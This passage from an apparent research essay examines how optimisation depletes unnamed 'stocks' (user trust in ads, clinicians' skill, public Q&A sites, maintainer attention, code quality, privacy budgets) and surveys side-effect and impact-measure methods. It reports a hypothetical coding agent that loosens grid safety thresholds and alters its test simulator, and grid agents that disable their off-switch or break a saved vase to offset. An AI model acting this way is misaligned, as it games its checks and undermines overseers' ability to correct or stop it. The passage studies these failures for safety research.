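An ordinary experiment, which shows two random groups different numbers of ads and compares their clicks, can't isolate this stock. Showing more ads also has an immediate effect on clicks, which is usually larger than the learned effect and varies with the season. *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) describes two solutions. One is to show both groups the same ads once the experiment ends. Any remaining difference in clicks must come from what the users learned earlier. The other is to draw a fresh comparison group every day from users who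 normally see the standard page. Both groups see the same heavy load of ads that day, but only one has been seeing that many for months, so the difference in clicks reflects what that group has learned.

Google tracked ten changes to its ads in this way. Each time, users' propensity to click moved towards a new level along a roughly exponential curve. In a hypothetical example, a service shows 10 per cent more ads and its revenue immediately rises by 10 per cent. Users' propensity to click then falls towards 85 per cent of its old level, closing 2 per cent of the remaining gap each day.

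| Days since the change | Propensity to click | Revenue compared with before |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | +10% |
| 14 | 96% | +6% |
| 46 | 91% | 0 |
| 90 | 87% | −4% |
| Long run | 85% | −6.5% |

A two-week test would recommend the change, and a system optimised on such tests would go on adding ads.

*Focus on the Long-Term* (Hohnhold and O'Brien, 2015) reports that users learned to click ads less (blindness) or more (sightedness) depending on the quality of the ads they had previously seen or clicked. Google could therefore predict this learned effect from short-term measurements, and it added the prediction to the objective it used to judge changes. In 2011 it changed its ad-ranking auction to account for each ad's long-term effect. It also cut the number of ads on its mobile search page by about half over two years.

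The stock recovered after these reductions. *Banner Ads Considered Harmful*, an essay on how advertising harms websites, quotes the Google researchers' account of one reduction, which Google extended to another tenth of the traffic each week for ten weeks. The click rate rose immediately in each group and then kept climbing as users learned that the ads were worth reading. The researchers estimated that long-term revenue would rise overall, but according to the essay, they did not publish the effect on how many users stayed.

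Google's method is slow because each study takes about three months and provides one data point for the model. Hohnhold and colleagues also found the effects of changes to the page's design much harder to predict than the effects of changes to the ads.

Other companies' experiments suggest that the learned effect is sometimes small. Yan, Tiwana and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring Long-term Impact of Ads on LinkedIn Feed*, used Google's design with about a million members in each main group. Members whose feed had ads closer together learned to click less, but this effect was much smaller than the immediate one. The learned effect was still growing after three months and was largest among members who rarely visited.

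Facebook has kept a random 0.5 per cent of its users almost free of ads since 2013. For *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads* (2024), Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues surveyed 53,166 people inside and outside this group and offered them money to give up Facebook for a month. The median price was $31.95 for users without ads and $31.04 for users with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Users with ads did, however, spend 9.4 per cent less time on the site. Several of the researchers worked for Meta, which owns Facebook. The paper also summarises an experiment at the music service Pandora, where 21 months of data showed that listeners were three times as sensitive to ads as a one-month test would have found.

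*Social media advertising loads as prices* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues, 2026) reports an independent experiment with 1,810 Facebook users that fits Google's finding about quality. Hiding 82 per cent of the ads raised time on the site by only 6 per cent. When the researchers instead replaced each user's ads with ads chosen for other people, time on the site eventually fell by 13 per cent.

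All these studies measure clicks, time or willingness to pay, not whether users believe what a service tells them, so they are only indirect evidence about trust.

### Clinicians' skill

Google could protect its stock by changing what its system optimised. That remedy isn't available when a tool does exactly what its designers want and the loss comes from how people use it. For example, some programs mark possible growths during a colonoscopy, a camera examination of the bowel. Doctors who rely on the marks may get less practice at searching for growths themselves, even though making doctors less skilled doesn't help the program do its task.

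Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. The centres introduced AI for colonoscopy in late 2021, then switched it on or off according to the date. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before and the three months after its introduction. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent, a drop of 6 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

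The study did not assign patients to the two periods at random. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, lists trends over time, different patients and the season as other possible explanations. Workload could also be a factor. The data include 795 colonoscopies from before AI was introduced and 1,382 from after, counting those done with AI, so the doctors may have been more hurried or tired in the second period. The number of advanced adenomas per examination did not change.

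A newer Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no loss. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table shows the share of colonoscopies in which they found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
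|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The inexperienced group did about as well after using AI as before, once the comparison adjusts for differences between doctors, though not between their patients. The Norwegian doctors also did more AI-assisted colonoscopies, an average of 134 each, compared with about 39 in the Polish data. If ordinary use quickly eroded skill, the loss should have been easier to see in Norway.

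The two results conflict less than they seem to, because a modest fall in detection would fit both, though the studies used different measures and programs. In the Polish study, the odds of finding an adenoma fell by an estimated 11 to 47 per cent. For experienced doctors in the Norwegian study, the range runs from a 24 per cent fall to a 12 per cent rise in the odds of finding a polyp. Three of the seven inexperienced doctors in Norway did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase, too few to show much about them individually. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports better later performance among doctors who trained with AI, but it covers only six doctors.

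van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), replying to the Polish study in the same journal, suggest that doctors may have moved their effort to other parts of the job, such as exposing more of the bowel wall or judging which growths matter. They argue that this is harmful only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills that doctors need when the AI is absent or wrong. They recommend regular practice with the AI switched off, and separate records of performance with and without it. Budzyń and colleagues answered that their study was meant to generate hypotheses, not to settle the question.

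They also point out that deskilling could make the AI look better than it is. Suppose doctors using AI find adenomas in 30 per cent of examinations. If their unaided rate is 28.4 per cent, the AI adds 1.6 percentage points. If their unaided rate falls to 22.4 per cent, the same AI appears to add 7.6 points, although no patient is better off. A hospital that judged the program by this difference would rate it more highly as its doctors lost skill.

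### Public knowledge sites

Programmers used to take their questions to Stack Overflow, a website where volunteers answer in public. When a programmer asks a chatbot instead, the answer usually stays private. The old answers remain online, but they go out of date as software changes, so the stock of useful answers shrinks unless people keep adding to it.

*LLMs and Stack Overflow Discussions* (2024) counted 543,533 answers before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 and 425,391 after it, a fall of 22 per cent. This comparison would also include any decline that had begun earlier. To account for such a decline, *Are Large Language Models a Threat to Digital Public Goods?* (2023) compared Stack Overflow with similar forums in Russian and Chinese, whose users had limited access to ChatGPT, and with mathematics forums, because ChatGPT was less capable in that subject. Weekly posts on Stack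 Overflow fell by 16 per cent relative to these forums.

Easy questions on Stack Overflow have declined most. Han, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production*, studied more than two million questions from 2020 to 2025 and had an AI model classify a sample of 54,600 by difficulty. Basic questions made up 33 per cent of the total before ChatGPT and about 7 per cent three years later, while advanced questions rose from 15 to 54 per cent. Topics that already had many questions lost share to rarer topics. There was no similar shift between topics from 2019 to 2022.

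These are shares, so they don't show that the number of advanced questions has risen. If the total number of questions fell by 72 per cent, the number of advanced questions would be unchanged, and with any larger fall it would be lower.

The loss of basic questions may do little harm if most of them repeated old ones, and it may even save volunteers some work. It is more serious if newcomers learn to answer hard questions by first answering easy ones. Han and colleagues measure questions, not the supply of people able to answer them, so their results don't show which is the case.

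Wikipedia faces a similar risk, because it recruits its editors from its readers. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs the site, reported in October 2025 that human page views were about 8 per cent lower than a year earlier. It attributed the fall partly to search engines and chatbots that answer questions directly, often with Wikipedia's own content. Fewer visits could lead to fewer or worse articles, but the fall in page views does not show that this has happened.

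Recovery would require people to contribute again. A chatbot could help by asking users for permission to publish their solved problems, or by sending readers to the source. Developers have some reason to build this in, because their models also learn from public answers. But each developer would bear the whole cost and share the benefit with its competitors, like the fishermen on the simulated lake.

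### The attention of volunteer maintainers

Chatbots reduced the number of questions that reached Stack Overflow's volunteers, but they increased the number of security reports that reached the volunteers at curl, a free program for transferring data over networks. The project paid rewards to people who reported security flaws, and chatbots made it easy to write a convincing report of a flaw that didn't exist.

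Daniel Stenberg, who leads curl, wrote in July 2025 that the project was receiving about two security reports a week, each of which occupied three or four people for half an hour to three hours. About 5 per cent of that year's reports had described a real vulnerability, down from more than 15 per cent in earlier years. At 5 per cent, the team reads 20 reports and spends 30 to 240 person-hours for each real flaw. At 15 per cent, it would read about seven reports.

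AI was probably not the only cause. Stenberg judged that about a fifth of the reports were worthless AI output, so most of the false ones did not obviously come from a chatbot. The tools could also be useful to skilled people. Later in 2025, curl's developers fixed about 50 bugs from a list one researcher had compiled using AI-assisted analysis.

Volunteers' willingness to keep volunteering is a stock, while the hours they spend in a given week are a flow. Replacing a maintainer who gives up could take years. Stenberg has described the strain on his team, but nobody has measured how much willingness is left. To reduce the strain, curl stopped paying rewards for reports at the end of January 2026, which removed the incentive to submit many in the hope that one would pay.

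### The maintainability of code

Maintainable code is code that other programmers can understand and change without breaking it. It clearly passes the test for a stock, because hurried changes make code harder to work with, the damage lasts until someone reorganises the code, and every later feature takes longer to build in the meantime.

*Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He et al., 2025) compared open-source projects that had adopted the AI coding tool Cursor with similar projects that had not. The adopters produced much more code at first, but the gain faded after about two months. Warnings from automated quality checks rose by about 30 per cent and code complexity by about 40 per cent, and both stayed high. In the study's statistical model, these increases were associated with slower development later. The projects chose whether to adopt Cursor, so the comparison may partly reflect other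 changes they made at the same time.

*Echoes of AI* (Borg et al., 2025), a randomised experiment with 151 participants, nearly all of them professional developers, found no such harm. Some participants added a feature to a web application, either with or without AI help. Others then extended the code without AI and without knowing how it had been written, and they took about as long with either kind. Both findings could be correct, because small flaws have little chance to accumulate in a single feature, while the projects that adopted Cursor made changes for months.

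Optimisation, like use, can deplete this stock. If developers train a coding agent only on whether its program passes the tests, the objective omits readability and the agent has no reason to preserve it. Developers can reward the agent for readable code, or at least test it on a long series of changes to the same program, so that its early shortcuts slow its later work. Even when the code is good, people who accept it without reading it may lose their understanding of the program.

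### The diversity of ideas

In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) asked 293 people to write very short stories. Some could get one idea from GPT-4, some could get up to five, and the rest had no help. Readers rated the stories from the five-idea group about 8 per cent more novel than those written without help. But the stories that drew on AI were more similar to one another.

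This can be a loss even if every writer improves, because a publisher or a research funder needs only the best few ideas. Suppose the quality of ideas follows a bell curve and a funder picks the best of 100 independent proposals. The winner is expected to be about 2.5 standard deviations above average. If AI help raises every proposal by 0.3 standard deviations but gives any two of them a correlation of 0.5, the winner is expected to be only 2.1 standard deviations above the old average.

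AI's effect on the diversity of ideas depends on the model and on how people encounter its ideas. In *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?*, Padmakumar and He found that essays became more alike when people wrote with a model trained on human feedback, but not with an earlier model that lacked this training, which suggests that optimisation for human approval contributed to the loss. Ashkinaze and colleagues (2024) found the opposite in an experiment with more than 800 people. Participants who saw many AI ideas among other people's produced a more varied set of ideas, though their individual ideas were no more creative.

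Similar stories don't by themselves show that a stock has shrunk, because the same writers might produce varied work again the next day. Liu and colleagues tested this in *When ChatGPT is Gone* (2024) with 61 students over seven days and a follow-up a month later. The students' gain in creativity disappeared when they lost access to ChatGPT, but their ideas remained more alike. With so few students, this is weak evidence, but if larger studies confirm it, diversity of ideas is a stock that AI systems can use up. Possible remedies include asking people to write down their own ideas before they consult a model, and giving different people different suggestions.

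### A stock with an exact ledger

The privacy of the people in a database is not a physical thing either, but its keeper can record exactly how much of it each use may cost. Differential privacy, which Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced in 2006, limits what published answers can reveal about any one person. A program adds random noise to every answer, and the amount of noise determines a number ε, the privacy loss. For any possible set of answers,

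chance of an answer in the set with a person's record ≤ e^ε × chance without it

and the same holds with the two chances exchanged. If ε is 0.1, one person's record changes the chance of any result by a factor of at most 1.105.

Losses from separate questions add up, so the keeper can set a total budget and subtract each loss from it. With a budget of ε = 1, a hospital can answer ten questions at 0.1 each and must then stop. Suppose an observer knew every other record and thought it equally likely that a certain patient was or wasn't in the database. After all ten answers, the observer could be at most 73 per cent sure either way. A count of patients at 0.1 is typically wrong by about 10. The hospital could instead answer 100 questions at 0.01 each, but each count would then typically be wrong by about 100.

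This stock doesn't recover, because nobody can withdraw a published answer. Data about new patients come with a new privacy budget, but they don't restore the budget already used up for the old patients. An operator that restores a daily budget of 1 every morning for the same records allows a total privacy loss of up to 365 in a year, which is no protection. This is the same mistake as resetting a simulated fishery to 500 tonnes at the start of each episode.

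The ledger is possible because every answer passes through one program and the designers choose the noise. They can calculate the most that an answer could reveal before they release it, without observing how anyone reacts. The calculation covers the worst case, so it holds whatever an observer already knows, and the designers can combine the losses with a simple rule. The ledger doesn't cover a stolen copy of the database, or answers from another organisation that holds the same records. It also doesn't determine how large the hospital's budget should be. The held-out test data described in the previous section have a similar ledger for the same reasons.

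A service can't keep such a ledger for trust, because the damage from a misleading headline depends on how people react, which designers learn only afterwards, if at all. A headline may drive away a new reader and hardly affect a loyal one, and a second may do far more damage than the first. Users also lose trust for reasons that no single service controls, such as a scandal at a competitor. A service could deduct a fixed amount for each misleading headline, but the total would reflect its own behaviour rather than how much trust was left.

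The closest substitute is an experiment like Google's. A news service could show a random group of readers fewer misleading headlines for several months, then show everyone the same accurate headlines and compare how many each group opens. This would estimate how much the usual headlines had reduced readers' willingness to read, but only after the reduction had happened.

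## Which stocks are hard to name in advance?

A floor, a budget or a penalty protects only a stock that somebody has thought of. A checklist would help designers who forget an obvious stock, but even careful people miss others. People miss stocks for different reasons, so a method that finds one may not find another.

### Why careful designers miss a stock

Some stocks seem too large to use up. Around 1930, chemists introduced chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) to replace poisonous or flammable refrigerants. An objective written then might have rewarded low cost and safety in the home, and CFCs would have scored well. Nobody would have added the ozone layer, which shields the ground from ultraviolet light, to that objective. Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland did not work out until 1974 that CFCs last long enough to reach the upper atmosphere, where they release chlorine that destroys ozone.

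Other stocks become visible only when they fail. An antibiotic works as well as ever until it meets resistant bacteria, and every use gives those bacteria an advantage. Even a laboratory test measures the loss by finding samples that the drug no longer kills. Marklund and colleagues imagine a coding agent that maintains an electricity grid's software and is rewarded for reducing outages. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which occur when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold. The agent loosens the thresholds, so there are fewer outages but the grid's safety margin shrinks. The agent also alters the simulator meant to test its code, and the loss may stay hidden until a catastrophic blackout.

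A stock can go unnoticed because people work too slowly to deplete it. American agencies invite the public to comment on proposed rules, and a large number of comments used to be fairly good evidence of public concern because each one took time to write. In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission received more than 22 million comments on its internet rules. New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake, including more than 7 million that one student had submitted with software. Fake comments on this scale deplete officials' trust in public comments, much as false security reports wore down curl's volunteers.

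When many users share a stock, each may see only a harmless part of the total use. Suppose twelve agents each catch 10 tonnes a year from the running example's 500 tonnes of fish. Any one of them alone could continue for ever, but together they take 120 tonnes a year and empty the sea in fourteen years. Privacy can be lost in the same way. In the 1990s, Massachusetts released hospital records of state employees without their names. The computer scientist Latanya Sweeney matched the birth dates, sexes and postcodes with a public voter list and identified the governor's record, which neither list would have revealed alone.

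A stock's value can also depend on needs that have not yet arisen. When a virus damaged Asian rice crops in the early 1970s, researchers in the Philippines tested thousands of rice samples and found strong resistance in a wild species, *Oryza nivara*. Before the outbreak, a farming program could have cleared that plant's habitat without its designers measuring any loss.

### How much a safe objective must contain

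Designers could try to write down everything that matters before the agent starts. Marklund and colleagues calculate a lower bound on the information this would take. In their model, an outcome is a whole future course of events, and the designers value each outcome somewhere between −1 and 1. The agent learns how the environment works and maximises a proxy reward that the designers give it.

The model counts performance as catastrophic if it falls below a threshold between two baselines. The upper baseline is the value of acting with no information at all, like a robot with random controls that simply falls over. The lower baseline is the value of skilfully optimising an objective unrelated to what the designers want. The result is then

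information needed ≥ divergence / attainability

The divergence is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between two biased coins. One lands heads with a probability equal to the threshold, and the other with a probability equal to the lower baseline plus half the standard deviation of its results. Attainability is the chance that a capable agent could bring about a particular outcome if it tried, averaged over the environments it might face. It is calculated for the outcome with the highest average. Dividing by attainability reflects the need for fallbacks. If any given outcome is possible in only one environment in a million, the designers need to identify roughly a million safe outcomes to be reasonably sure that one is available.

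The table uses a simple version in which every outcome is either safe or unsafe and the designers want at least an even chance of a safe one.

| Share of outcomes that are safe | Chance that a given outcome is attainable | Least information needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.5 kilobytes |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1 million | 0.5 megabytes |
| 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 1 billion | 1.7 gigabytes |

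For the coding agent, Marklund and colleagues suggest that a single outcome might take terabytes to specify and that the designers might need millions or billions of outcomes. No designer could supply that much data. But both figures are illustrative, and the total depends heavily on their true values, which nobody knows.

It also depends on how far the agent can generalise. The main theorem rules out generalisation between outcomes and assumes that their values are unrelated to what the agent can bring about. Marklund and colleagues argue that grouping outcomes of equal value helps little if those in a group are all equally attainable, but this seems wrong for many stocks. "At least 500 tonnes of fish" describes a vast group of outcomes, and a capable agent can nearly always reach one of them. If attainability is close to 1 and one group in 1,000 is safe, the minimum information needed falls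 to about 4 bits. Naming a stock, when people can, is therefore a very easy way to convey information.

The bound applies only to an objective that the designers fix before the agent learns about its environment. Marklund and colleagues leave open whether continually updating the objective can avoid catastrophe. They suggest that designers could give feedback on what they see the agent do, that the agent could ask about outcomes it is unsure of, or that it could learn from the environment itself what people want.

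### What people have already kept

An unbroken vase in the middle of a busy room is evidence that its owner has been walking around it. Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019) built an algorithm on this idea in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*. It assumes that a person, Alice, acted in the environment for some time before the robot arrived and usually chose the better actions by her own standards. For each possible set of preferences, the algorithm adds up the probabilities of all the ways Alice could have produced the present state. It picks the preferences that make this state most likely and adds them to the reward the designers wrote.

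Suppose the boats in the fishery could have emptied the sea in any of the last 20 years. People who cared about the fish would never have done this, while people who didn't care would have had a 10 per cent chance of doing it each year. If the two kinds of people seemed equally likely at first, finding fish still in the sea raises the probability that the people in the fishery care from 50 to 89 per cent. After only five years, it would be 63 per cent. But if the boats were too weak to empty the sea, the surviving fish are not evidence either way, and the probability stays at 50 per cent.

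The algorithm therefore misses stocks that survived because people were too slow to deplete them. In one test, a vase stood far from any route Alice would have taken, so the robot learned almost no preference about it and broke it. The robot spared the vase when it didn't know where Alice had started, because from some starting points she would have had to avoid it. That uncertainty helps only if people might have had the chance to do the damage. Shah and colleagues give the atmosphere's oxygen as an example of something people need but did not arrange. The algorithm would not infer that people want it, and in 1930 it would not have inferred that they wanted the ozone layer either.

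In another test, the depletable stock was batteries for a toy train. Alice had started with two, and when the robot arrived, one was gone and the train was running. The algorithm correctly inferred that she wanted the train to run and didn't mind using batteries. Two simpler methods that penalised changes to the world failed when the stated reward didn't mention the train, because they treated using a battery as damage. But the algorithm could go badly wrong with a stock that people have depleted by mistake. From the state of the northern cod in 1992, for example, it might infer that people wanted very few cod.

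The algorithm also needs a full model of how the environment works and a list of features, such as the number of broken vases. It can work out how much a listed feature matters, but it can't add new features to the list.

### Asking before changing anything

Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2018), in *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality*, divide the features of the world into those the agent may change, those it must not change and those it doesn't know whether it may change. The agent leaves the unknown ones alone until the user gives permission. Asking about all of them would be tedious, so the agent first works out which ones matter.

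The method first plans as if it could change every unknown feature, and notes which ones the plan changes. It then plans again, with changes to different combinations of those features forbidden, and repeats this until no new features appear. In one example, a robot has to cross some rooms to turn off a switch. The quickest route dirties a carpet, and the alternatives involve opening a door and sometimes moving one of two boxes. A third box and another door don't matter because the best plan never changes them, whatever the user answers.

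If the agent can ask only a few questions, it chooses them to minimise its maximum regret, the most it could lose by not having asked something better. Suppose a fishing agent has a safe plan but could catch 20 more tonnes a year by dredging a patch of seabed, or 8 more by fishing a spawning ground. If it may ask one question, it asks about the seabed, because at worst the user says no and the agent misses 8 tonnes from the spawning ground that it would have been allowed to catch. If it asked about the spawning ground instead, it could miss 20 tonnes from a seabed it was allowed to dredge. A follow-up, *Querying to Find a Safe Policy under Uncertain Safety Constraints*, covers the case where the agent has no safe plan and must find one, or prove that none exists, with as few questions as possible.

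An AI system that asks its user questions can bring up a stock that no designer would have named. A planning program that knew CFCs reached the ozone layer could have asked a useful question in 1930. Asking works less well when the stock is shared. If one of the twelve fishing agents asks whether it may take 10 tonnes a year, a user who sees only that agent would reasonably say yes.

The questions also need a different form for stocks. Zhang and colleagues treat a feature as either changed or unchanged, but almost any catch changes the amount of fish. If the stock were at 500 tonnes, an agent that had to leave it unchanged would have to catch exactly 100 tonnes a year. Asking how far the stock may fall would be more useful.

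An agent can't ask about something its model leaves out. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects* (2022) gives the example of a robot that pushes a box over a rug without knowing that this dirties the rug. Possible remedies are to let the robot learn from users' feedback or to reshape its environment. The fishery's designers could reshape the environment, for example, by placing obstacles to trawlers on part of the seabed, which would protect everything living there whether or not anyone had listed it.

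Language models could help fill the gaps in a list because they have learned from written accounts of past damage. A model could draft a long list of stocks that an agent might affect, and the method of Zhang and colleagues could remove those the agent has no reason to touch. The list would probably be weakest for harms that nobody has written about, and it would be useful only if the agent acted on it. According to *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026), researchers have mostly evaluated language-model agents for unrequested changes rather than training them to avoid such changes. In the paper's experiments, agents were trained on examples of single mistakes, and none learned to ask which contact the user meant when this was unclear in new tasks. Developers may also have to train agents on examples of good questions.

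### Treating the stated reward as evidence

An agent can also allow for the possibility that its designers forgot something. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, treat the reward that designers write as evidence of what they want in the situations they had in mind. They assume that designers tend to choose a reward that produces good behaviour in training. For each candidate for the true reward,

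probability ∝ prior × e^(β × candidate's score for the trained behaviour) / normaliser

The trained behaviour is the behaviour that the stated reward produces in the training environment, and β reflects how good the designers are at writing rewards. The normaliser adjusts for how well other stated rewards would have scored under the same candidate.

In one test, a designer rewards a robot for reaching a target quickly and staying off the grass. The training maps contain only dirt, grass and targets, but 5 per cent of the terrain in later maps is lava. Any value for lava would have led to the same behaviour in training, so the agent cannot infer lava's value from the designer's reward. It therefore plans for the worst of the likely rewards and goes around the lava. This also worked when the robot had only raw sensor data and no lava detector, but less well when the designer's reward depended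 on a classifier that had not been trained on lava.

When such an agent is very unsure, its behaviour depends on the reference point it compares plans with. If that is its starting state, it tends to stay where it is. If it is the agent's average behaviour in training, the agent tries to repeat that behaviour, and this gave the best results in the lava test. A fishing agent might stop fishing with the first reference point and keep fishing with the second.

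The method can create a minimum stock level that nobody specified. Suppose designers train a fishing agent in ten-year episodes that start with 500 tonnes of fish, and its boats can land 120 tonnes a year. The stock can't fall below 241 tonnes in that time, so training gives no information about what lower stocks are worth. If the candidate rewards can score low stocks separately, a cautious agent will avoid them. But it will also treat the fall from 500 to 241 tonnes as approved, even if the designers looked only at the catch and approved the fall by mistake.

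The candidate rewards must include one close to the true reward. As *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) points out, they need not be limited to the rewards that designers can choose from. For example, some could include a value for seabirds even if the stated reward can refer only to catch.

This caution suits stocks whose value depends on future needs, since the agent would avoid clearing an unfamiliar habitat. But it would also avoid unfamiliar things that are good, such as a giant pot of gold, an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues. They expect agents will need to ask their designers about such cases.

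### Revising the objective in time

Designers who can't list every stock at the start can revise the objective at regular reviews, as described in the second section. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call the utility gained per unit of resource an attribute's sensitivity. In the recommender, this is 1 divided by twice the attribute's value. When revenue is at 1 and diversity at 7, their sensitivities are 0.5 and about 0.07, so shifting resources from diversity to revenue gains much more utility than it loses.

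By Theorem 3, if the designers reward the most sensitive attributes, then any efficient change close to the current state that raises the proxy also raises true utility. An efficient agent lowers an omitted attribute only when this frees resources for a rewarded one. If the agent isn't assumed to be efficient, it might destroy a great deal of well-being for a tiny gain in revenue, and by Proposition 3 the only guaranteed protection is to switch it off immediately.

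Proposition 4 also limits the agent's speed. Its maximum speed multiplied by the time between reviews must be less than the distance over which Theorem 3's guarantee holds. Suppose the recommender's agent raises revenue and engagement by half a unit each per week, taking the resources equally from diversity and well-being.

| Week | Revenue and engagement, each | Diversity and well-being, each | True utility |
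|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 7 | 16 |
| 4 | 3 | 6.4 | 18.8 |
| 6 | 4 | 5.8 | 19.7 |
| 8 | 5 | 5 | 20 |
| 10 | 6 | 3.7 | 19.5 |
| 12 | 7 | 1 | 16 |

Designers who review the system every four weeks can switch it off in week eight, when its results are best. If they reviewed it every six weeks, they would find nothing wrong in week six, because revenue and engagement are still the most sensitive attributes. By the next review, in week twelve, the whole gain would be gone. An interval that is safe at the start can therefore be too long later. If the agent worked ten times as fast, it would pass the best point in less than six days.

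Timing matters much less if the agent can hold everything outside its objective constant, as general impact measures try to do. In that case, the designers reward the most and the least sensitive attributes together, and Proposition 5 shows that repeated revisions lead to the best possible state. In the recommender, the agent would first trade diversity for revenue until both reached 5, then do the same with well-being and engagement. It would stop there because the objective includes both attributes in each trade.

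Revision suits a stock whose value depends on future needs, if some of it is left when the need arises. Researchers could breed resistance into rice because *Oryza nivara* still grew in the wild. But designers can't rank an attribute they haven't noticed. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model also assumes that the world stops changing when the designers switch the agent off. By contrast, after countries agreed in 1987 to cut CFC production, the CFCs already in the air went on destroying ozone for decades.

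## Can a general impact measure protect a stock that nobody named?

An impact measure is a general penalty for changing the world, or for changing what can still be achieved in it. Designers don't have to list what it protects, so it might cover a stock that they forgot and the agent never asked about. In the running example, the measure should permit a catch of 100 tonnes from a stock of 500, because regrowth can replace that catch indefinitely. Without anyone telling the agent that fish matter, it should also discourage a catch of 120, which eventually exhausts the stock.

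### If everything else stayed the same

Proposition 2 of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggests that a general impact measure could protect an unnamed stock. Suppose the agent holds all the attributes missing from its proxy objective at their starting values, and the proxy scores the included attributes exactly as true utility would with the missing ones at those values. Substituting those values into the true utility function shows that the proxy equals true utility in every state the agent can reach, so any gain on the proxy is a real gain.

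If the content recommender from the second section starts with revenue and engagement at 1 and diversity and well-being at 5, some user attention is unused. The agent can then raise revenue and engagement to 5 without changing the other two, which increases true utility from 12 to 20. If diversity and well-being instead start at 7, they already take up nearly all the attention and the agent can't improve anything, so the proposition rules out harm without guaranteeing a benefit.

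In the fishery, holding the stock at 500 tonnes correctly permits a catch of 100 tonnes and forbids one of 120. But an agent can't easily hold constant a large set of attributes that nobody has identified, as Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge. Practical impact measures instead penalise changes to the world as a whole, and most no longer compare the world with its starting state.

### What can still be achieved

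The usual form is

reward − weight × deviation from a baseline state

The simplest deviation is how hard it would be to get back to the baseline. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, point out that this gives the same penalty for breaking one vase as for breaking a hundred, because the agent can't undo either. Their alternative considers every state the agent might want to reach. If the agent needs N steps to get from one state to another, the reachability of the second is γᴺ, where γ is a discount factor. Then

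relative reachability penalty = average over all states of max(0, reachability from the baseline − reachability from the current state)

In one test, a box blocked an agent's way on a small grid. The shortest route involved pushing the box into a corner, where it would stay permanently. A slightly longer route involved pushing it to the side, leaving the agent on the other side of the box and unable to restore the original position exactly. The simple measure gave both routes the maximum penalty, so the agent took the shorter one. Relative reachability gave the corner route a larger penalty because that route made every state with the box elsewhere unreachable, so the agent took the longer one.

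Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replaced states with goals. Their method, attainable utility preservation, gives the agent a set of auxiliary goals besides its task. It calculates how well the agent could do on each one after an action and after doing nothing:

penalty = sum over auxiliary goals of |value after the action − value after doing nothing|

The agent's reward is then the task reward minus λ × penalty / scale. The scale is the total value of the auxiliary goals after the agent does nothing, and λ sets how cautious the agent is. The auxiliary goals don't have to include what the designers really want. An action that wrecks something useful tends to make many goals harder to achieve, so protecting a few arbitrary goals may protect the right one too.

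### Compared with what?

The starting state is a natural baseline for an impact measure, but using it also penalises changes that the agent didn't cause. Krakovna and colleagues built a grid world in which a conveyor belt carried sushi to a hungry person. An agent penalised for departures from the starting state took the sushi off the belt so that the person wouldn't eat it.

An impact measure can instead compare the world with what it would be if the agent had never acted. This removes the problem but creates another. In a second grid, the agent earned a reward for saving a vase that was about to fall off the belt. The vase would have broken without the agent, so an intact vase counted as a deviation. The agent collected its reward and then put the vase back on the belt to break. Krakovna and colleagues call this offsetting.

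The stepwise baseline is what would have happened if the agent had done nothing instead of its latest action. The agent is penalized for each action only once, so it gains nothing by undoing good work later. To include delayed effects, the method simulates a period of inaction after the action and after doing nothing, then compares the results. With this baseline, agents using either relative reachability or attainable utility avoided both interference and offsetting.

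Turner and colleagues found the same in five small grids. With the stepwise baseline and a model of the environment, attainable utility preservation gave the best outcome in all five. Relative reachability, with the older baseline of never having acted, failed in two, and in one of these the agent disabled its off-switch. Staying switched on keeps more states reachable, and relative reachability penalises only losses. Attainable utility preservation also penalises gains, so the agent left the switch alone. It worked with randomly generated auxiliary goals, and in one grid five were enough.

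### A larger test

*SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) introduced a much harder test than these grids, which had only dozens of states. It is based on Conway's Game of Life, in which simple rules make patterns of cells grow, move and die. The agent earns points for building or removing certain patterns, and it can easily destroy green patterns that don't affect its reward. Some levels contain spawners, which keep producing new cells at random.

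A penalty for departing from the starting state worked badly with spawners, because in otherwise empty areas agents would destroy the spawners rather than let them create anything new. This penalty could likewise discourage a fishing agent from letting a depleted stock recover. With larger penalties, the agents tended to do nothing.

Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, then tried attainable utility preservation with a single auxiliary goal. They had the agent move at random and trained a small network to compress what the agent saw into one number. The auxiliary goal was to make that number large. The table compares the result with that of the same learning algorithm without a penalty.

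| Task | Damage to green patterns, relative to no penalty | Reward |
|---|---|---|
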